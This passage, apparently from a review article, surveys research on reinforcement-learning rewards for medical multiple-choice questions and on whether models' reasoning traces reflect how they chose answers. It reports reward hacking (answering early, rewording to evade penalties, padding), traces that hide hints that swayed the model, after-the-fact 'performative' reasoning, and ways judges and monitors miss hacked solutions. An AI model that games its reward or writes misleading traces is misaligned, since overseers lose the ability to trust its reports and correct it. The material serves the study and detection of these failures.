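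When the reward penalized early answers, the model found other wordings that gave the answer away just as early. A second change, penalizing wrong answers, slightly lowered accuracy and made early answers more common. The paper doesn't explain the second result. One possibility is that a larger reward gap between right and wrong letters makes the format penalty, and PPO's penalty for drifting from the original model, matter less by comparison.

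The model also never learned to check its own work. DeepSeek's researchers and others had reported "aha moments" in mathematics, when a model stops, notices a mistake and corrects it. Zhang and colleagues found none, and their model's traces were much shorter than is usual in mathematics and coding. The team suggests penalizing very short traces, or teaching the model with long worked explanations before reinforcement learning begins.

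### Results on a second test

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-3B to give the correct answer directly. The two models scored about the same on MedQA. On the 818 health questions in MMLU-Pro, which neither model had trained on, the reinforcement-learning model scored about 8 points higher. Each score on that test has a standard error of at most 1.7 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap.

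Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught shortcuts specific to MedQA, while reinforcement learning taught reasoning that carries over to other questions. The gap is good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of one question set. It is weaker evidence of medical reasoning because, as with AlphaMed, both tests list answer options, and skill at handling options could also carry over.

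The two models also differed in both their training method and whether they could write before answering, so the gap may come from either difference or both. A third copy, fine-tuned on worked explanations, would help to separate the two effects.

### A reward with penalties

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed a reward to prevent the behaviour from stages 4 and 5. They subtract two penalties from the reward for the answer:

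$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{misplaced}}$$

To calculate the early-answer penalty, a program turns the trace into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. The penalty for misplaced reasoning is a fixed amount that applies when the model writes too many words before the opening tag.

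A trace with a similarity of 0.8 loses 0.4 points whether its answer is right or wrong. Answering early would have to raise accuracy by 40 percentage points to make up for this, so the penalty is large enough to discourage it, but detecting early answers is harder. The program compares the whole trace with each phrase, without checking where the answer appears. An early answer followed by a long explanation could escape the penalty, while a short, sound argument that ends with "the answer is" could lose points. Zhang and colleagues had already seen their model evade a penalty by changing its wording.

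Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 four-option MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each set. In the table, violations are responses that triggered either detector. According to the paper, the versions without penalties had supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning as well as RLVR.

| Model and training | MedQA, right (%) | MedQA, violations (%) | MMLU-Pro health, right (%) | MMLU-Pro health, violations (%) |
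|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, untrained | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, no penalties | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, penalties | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no penalties | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, penalties | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

The penalties clearly reduced violations by Qwen on both tests. Qwen's 6-point gain on MedQA is less certain, because each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The untrained Qwen scored well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so much of its later improvement probably came from learning the format. Llama gained little on MedQA, and on MMLU-Pro the version with penalties had the lowest accuracy and the most violations.

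These violation rates are weak evidence about early answers. When Tarek and Beheshti varied the detectors' thresholds, they found early answers in at most 1 per cent of responses even without the penalties, and misplaced text in 13 per cent. With the penalties, the figures were 0 and 2 per cent. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether a penalty keeps text inside the tags. Training may also have been too short for the models to learn to answer first, since they saw about 1 per cent as many questions as Med-RLVR did over its ten passes. The same detectors also set the penalty and measured the result, so a model that had learned to evade them would appear to have improved.

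Two further checks are inconclusive. Fifteen people preferred the penalized Llama's responses to the untrained model's by more than five to one, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other training. (The published χ² is 13.36, but a preference this strong among 150 judgments would give at least 27.) GPT-4o and MedGemma also graded responses, but their ratings of reasoning quality and reward hacking were almost uncorrelated.

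Other developers require reasoning more directly. *ClinicalGPT-R1* (2025) gives a correct diagnosis 1 point, a wrong one 0.1 and any response without reasoning 0, so a wrong answer with reasoning scores higher than a lucky guess without any. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that read images, multiplies the score for the answer by a score for the reasoning, so a correct letter after irrelevant reasoning gets only the small format reward. This avoids the need to list forbidden phrases, but it depends on a judge that can recognize bad reasoning.

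### Larger models and other subjects

Zhang and colleagues saw similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B, but suspected that larger models, or models that began with supervised fine-tuning, might be less prone to them. AlphaMed gives some support to this view, since it wrote numbered steps under an answer-only reward. But both AlphaMed models started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama, and Liu and colleagues had already prompted the smaller version to reason step by step when they measured question difficulty. Their reward also required the response to end with the answer. They show sample traces but don't track trace length or early answers during training.

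*Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) describes a medical model with 32 billion parameters that was trained first on about 140,000 reasoning examples, then with GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone. In one run, the average response fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465. The reward in that run penalized overlong responses, so we can't infer from the fall how rewarding only the correct letter would affect length. A later version of the reward favoured short responses when the answer was right and long ones when it was wrong. Responses then grew gradually, but the model began padding them with repeated phrases, and the developers had to penalize repetition.

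Even with a larger model and supervised preparation, the model sometimes reached the right letter through illogical or false reasoning, though Adly and colleagues don't report how often. Med-RLVR answered before reasoning, but nothing in their account shows this model doing so. Around step 526, soon after its first pass through the questions, it put asterisks around nearly every word and added meaningless filler, then recovered. Reinforcement learning raised its MedQA score only from 86.9 to 87.1 per cent.

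Traces have also shrunk without an explicit length penalty. *Clinical-R1* (2025) reports that a medical model with 3 billion parameters often left necessary steps out of its explanations when it was rewarded only for correctness. A reward that also covered the structure of the reasoning gave equal or better accuracy on three medical tests. In *Med-R1* (2025), which trains models on questions about medical images, responses quickly became shorter and then fluctuated in length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO. A short trace can still be sound, so these results don't establish that the models answered first.

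Evidence from science is less direct. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 24-billion-parameter model on about 15,800 multiple-choice questions about properties such as toxicity and scent. They collected its correct responses and used a language model to discard those with poor reasoning. They then trained a final model on the remaining responses, along with those from copies trained on other tasks. The filtering can remove some correct answers with bad reasoning, but the last round of reinforcement learning again did not take the quality of the reasoning into account.

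The closest study in law, *Better Call Reward* (2026), trains Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Its reward depends on the number of citations, legal terms and words, not on whether the answer is correct, so the study can't show whether legal multiple-choice questions produce the same changes as medical ones.

Reasoning traces may lose their content even when questions don't list options. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 logic, mathematics and puzzle tasks. On 19 of them, the final answer depended less on the trace after training. On a task that requires several changes to a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy could improve while its traces became vague plans that left out the intermediate grids. On tasks where the trace had little effect on the answer, a copy of the model trained to answer without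 reasoning did about as well.

Yu and colleagues also tested the remedy that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. On eight tasks with uninformative traces, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the model's answers depended much more on its traces after reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was higher. On the grid task, it now wrote out the result of each step.

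## Tests of whether the reasoning produced the answer

When a trace opens with the answer, the explanation clearly came second. A trace with its steps in the usual order can also be an explanation written after the fact, and its wording may not reveal this. There are three separate questions to ask about a trace. Is it correct? Does it support the option the model chose? Did it determine the choice? The pregnancy question shows how the answers can differ:

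| What the trace contains | What led to the choice | Correct? | Supports the choice? | Determined it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound argument for nitrofurantoin, then E | Nitrofurantoin stood out from the other antibiotics | Yes | Yes | No |
| A diagnosis of pneumonia, nitrofurantoin as its treatment, then E | The mistaken argument | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sound argument for nitrofurantoin, then A | A habit of answering A | Yes | No | No |
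| Sound reasons to reject ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, then E | Elimination, then a guess | Yes | In part | In part |

A physician could spot the problem in the last three rows by reading the trace. The trace in the first row would look like a genuine solution, so only an experiment can reveal the problem there.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the stated steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour. The paper found such behaviour on ordinary yes/no questions without planted hints.

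### Planting a hint

In the most common experiment, a model answers a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours ampicillin. If the model switches to ampicillin, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young (2026), who extended the test in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised these rates modestly, then stopped raising them. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the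 time. This result is the most relevant to multiple-choice training, where a model also earns no extra reward for reporting a shortcut.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and a judge model found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. The rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint was an answer key obtained without authorization, 53.9 per cent when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was a statement that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

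The absolute rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second classifier, which started with a keyword search, put Qwen3.5-27B at 98.9 per cent, while the judge model put it at 68.3. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. Chua and Evans (*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, 2025) made one such comparison and found that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than non-reasoning models did.

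In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested newer models on 8,627 medical multiple-choice questions. They followed the options with one sentence that either gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that it was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21 per cent of the time after the evidence and 49 per cent after the assertion. A small DeepSeek-R1 model (14 billion parameters) chose it 63 and 73 per cent of the time.

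On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad compared traces with the responses that users see. Depending on the model and the cue, 81 to 98 per cent of traces mentioned the added sentence, but only 7 to 90 per cent of responses did. GPT-5.4 mentioned the bare assertion in 13 per cent of its responses. It chose the asserted option in 61 per cent of the cases where its response didn't mention the assertion. A second model detected 78 per cent of corrupted decisions from an open model's traces, with 5 per cent false alarms, but at most 32 per cent from any model's responses.

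Hint tests are limited for studying multiple-choice training because they plant the cause as a sentence in the prompt, and a preference for one letter, or for the option that stands out, has no such sentence for a model to mention. Young's sixth hint came closest to testing this kind of preference. It moved a wrong answer to position A, but only 186 of 5,976 runs switched to that answer, and Young left them out of the acknowledgement rates. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models worked examples in which B was always correct. On 100 MedQA questions, the models then chose B when it was wrong only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, so there was almost no influence for them to disclose. A high acknowledgement rate for planted hints therefore doesn't mean that a model would disclose a shortcut it had learned in training.

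### Removing evidence and transplanting traces

A hint test measures whether a model reports an outside influence. In *Position, Not Provenance*, a study of medical image questions, Basu (2026) distinguishes this from whether the model's own reasoning drives its answer. To test for the second, a researcher has to change the reasoning, or what it relies on, and see whether the answer changes too.

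Afolabi and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the MedQA questions in at most five steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that models often write their reasons after choosing an answer.

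That conclusion is too strong, because medical questions contain overlapping evidence. Without the words "no fever", the pregnancy question still describes burning on urination and no tenderness over the kidneys, and a careful physician would still answer nitrofurantoin. Deletions lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points, so they did more harm than good. The paper states that they improved answers more often than they harmed them, but it compares the share of right answers spoiled with the share of wrong answers repaired, and each model had 86 to 92 right answers and only 8 to 14 wrong ones.

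Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces in which the small DeepSeek-R1 model had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace at regular points, added the beginning to the same question with the misleading sentence removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still reached the wrong answer, the beginning of the trace must have carried the influence of the misleading sentence.

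After made-up evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35 per cent of the way through the trace, compared with about 72 per cent after a bare assertion. So a trace can help to determine an answer without showing where the influence came from. The difference in timing is less certain, because there were only 20 traces of each kind. There was also no comparison with ordinary traces, so the late rise after an assertion may just reflect when models normally settle on an answer.

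### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

If a model has already settled on an answer halfway through its trace, the second half can't have produced it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using four-option questions from MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and from GPQA's hardest subset. They made three predictions of the final letter at successive points in each trace:

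1. **Forced answer.** They cut the trace and prompted the model to choose a letter immediately.
2. **Probe.** They trained a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to predict the letter it would eventually choose.
3. **Monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and judged whether it had committed to an answer, and to which one.

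On MMLU, the forced answers and the probe predicted the final letter well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the probe and the monitor by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, a smaller difference between the two sets.

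On an MMLU question about what people meant by "New World Order", a probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90 per cent probability before the model wrote any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent throughout.

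Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. But the monitor detects only a stated commitment, so part of the gap comes from models that check an answer before stating it, which isn't deceptive. Some of the deliberation was also genuine. Second thoughts and sudden realizations were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less confident. On GPQA, the accuracy of forced answers rose with the length of the trace, which is good evidence that the reasoning contributed to the choice.

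If a probe can predict the model's answer at the start of its reasoning, that answer could come from knowledge of the subject, from elimination or from a clue in the options. To find out which, a researcher could run the probe again at the same point with the question stem removed. If it predicted the same letter from the options alone, the model probably didn't need the question to choose it.

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision could also be detecting only the option the model is about to name. Just before a trace rejects ciprofloxacin, for example, the model's activations must contain what it needs to write "ciprofloxacin". In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes to predict the next option named and the final answer. On artificial puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option, the probes identified that option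 96.6 per cent of the time and the final answer only 22.1 per cent, close to chance. But on MMLU, with a different model and a different type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option named. The problem is therefore real but doesn't appear to undermine Boppana and colleagues' MMLU result, which the forced answers also support.

### Experts audit the method

None of these experiments checks whether the reasoning is correct. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* by auditing 3,528 solutions to competition-level and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer but replaces the essential step with a search, a guess or an unsupported assertion.

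In one chemistry problem, the model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulphate, confirms that the percentage fits, and stops. It never calculates the percentage for the other candidates, thallium carbonate and thallium nitrate, but a check of individual steps would find no error because every statement is true. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 14.7 per cent of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0 per cent of the clean ones for minor slips.

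Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions without knowing how an automated auditor had classified them. Ren and colleagues used these labels to tune a panel of three judge models, which then audited the whole collection:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) | Correct and not flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
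| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 also served as the judges. No model judged its own solutions, so each of these three was assessed by only two judges, who both had to agree to flag a solution. This may have lowered the three models' flag rates. The panel flagged solutions to harder problems much more often. Counting both right and wrong solutions, it flagged 2.2 per cent on easy problems, 28.3 per cent on competition problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

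The panel missed 39 per cent of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat all their hacking rates as lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30 per cent, because wrongly flagged clean solutions would outnumber missed hacks. An earlier version of the audit, which used a single judge, gives better evidence for their claim. Correcting its results with the expert labels raised the estimated rates for three strong models in every subject, in chemistry from about 21 to 38 per cent.

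We can't use the audit to estimate how often models take shortcuts on medical or legal multiple-choice questions. Its definition explicitly allows eliminating listed options, and Ren and colleagues advise against applying it to subjects where recalling a fact is the intended method. Comparable audits by clinicians or lawyers are hard to find. Five physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study rated answers to patients' questions from an online forum, but those questions had no answer key. The closest medical figures are Guo and colleagues' rates of correct answers with flawed reasoning.

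Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, and they propose a controlled training experiment to test this. Their data don't clearly support or contradict the conjecture. On a fixed set of problems, the hacking rate fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent over three GPT versions and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent over three Gemini versions. It fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2 per cent with Opus 4.8. These versions differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

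Ren and colleagues also tried prompts that forbade shortcuts and let the models decline to answer. With the strictest prompt, the accuracy of the three judge models fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, but the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers the panel had flagged as hacked. A model could also respond to such a prompt by presenting a guess more convincingly, which the panel might not notice because it reads only the text.

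### Requiring a sound trace and a correct answer

The last column of the table gives credit only when the answer is correct and the method acceptable. CoT-Pass@K applies a similar standard to repeated attempts, requiring at least one of *K* attempts to have both a correct answer and a correct reasoning trace. The older measure, Pass@K, requires only a correct answer. It works badly on multiple-choice questions because 16 blind guesses among four options include the right one 99 per cent of the time.

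*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced the measure to compare models before and after RLVR on five sets of mathematics problems. A small DeepSeek model checked each trace several times. The paper argues that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning inflate the base model's Pass@K, and that RLVR promotes correct reasoning even though it rewards only the answer.

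The claim is plausible for the questions used in training, although lucky guesses would weaken the effect on multiple-choice questions. The paper states that its theory doesn't guarantee the same improvement on new questions.

Yu and colleagues found that on nearly half of their tasks, answers depended less on the trace after training. This qualifies the CoT-Pass@K result but doesn't contradict it, because CoT-Pass@K measures whether a trace is correct, while Yu and colleagues measured whether it influenced the answer. Training could make traces correct more often while reducing their influence on the answer, as in the top row of the pregnancy table.

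### Rewarding the process

A developer can also assess the reasoning during training. *FaithMed* (2026) compared a reward for the answer alone with two rewards that also covered the reasoning process, one given for the whole response and the other at each step. The table gives average accuracy over seven medical tests, including MedQA and MedMCQA. In the table, "worked examples" means supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

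| Model | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Answer only (%) | Plus whole response (%) | Plus each step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 38.6 | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| 1.7 billion, after worked examples | 41.0 | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 52.5 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |

Rewarding each step gave the best average in every row, but part of the gain came from one test of clinical calculations, MedCalc-Bench. Without it, the advantage over the answer-only reward is 6.9 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. When the smaller model had first been trained on worked examples, the advantage is 0.2 points. Step rewards may therefore teach much the same thing as worked examples do. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the reasoning traces became more faithful.

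*MedAgent-R1* (2026) measured both accuracy and fabrication in a medical model that looks up evidence. The model's reward withholds credit for a correct answer when the reasoning is unfaithful to the evidence. With the full reward, the model had an accuracy of 75.12 per cent and a fabrication rate of 4.7 per cent. Without any reward for faithfulness, accuracy was almost the same (74.80 per cent), but the fabrication rate was 28.5 per cent, up from 16.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. In this experiment, reinforcement learning without a faithfulness reward improved accuracy but made fabrication worse, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

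How much a process reward can achieve depends on the judge. If a judge had to separate sound solutions from hacked ones among correct answers, and had the same error rates as Ren and colleagues' panel, its *J*, the measure of signal quality for noisy verifiers, would be 1 − 0.39 − 0.17 = 0.44. An answer-only reward would have a *J* of zero on the same task.

But the panel's mistakes follow patterns that a model could learn to exploit. It recognized only 44 per cent of the expert-confirmed hacks in chemistry, where spotting one can mean recalculating the figures for rival compounds. The single judge in the earlier version of the audit accepted a model's claim to have shown exhaustively that a number was prime, but an expert calculated that the number equals 23² × 1867. Training a model against such a judge could teach it to write text that only looks like a derivation.

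Even a perfect judge of the text couldn't tell whether the trace determined the choice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about checklists, which can verify what a model wrote but not why. Rewarding this kind of faithfulness would require an experiment on each rollout, such as changing the trace and sampling a new answer. Huang and colleagues' bonus for making the same choice after a shuffle comes closer to this, because it tests whether the trace is enough to lead the model back to the same option. But a trace written to justify a choice the model had already made could also pass that test.
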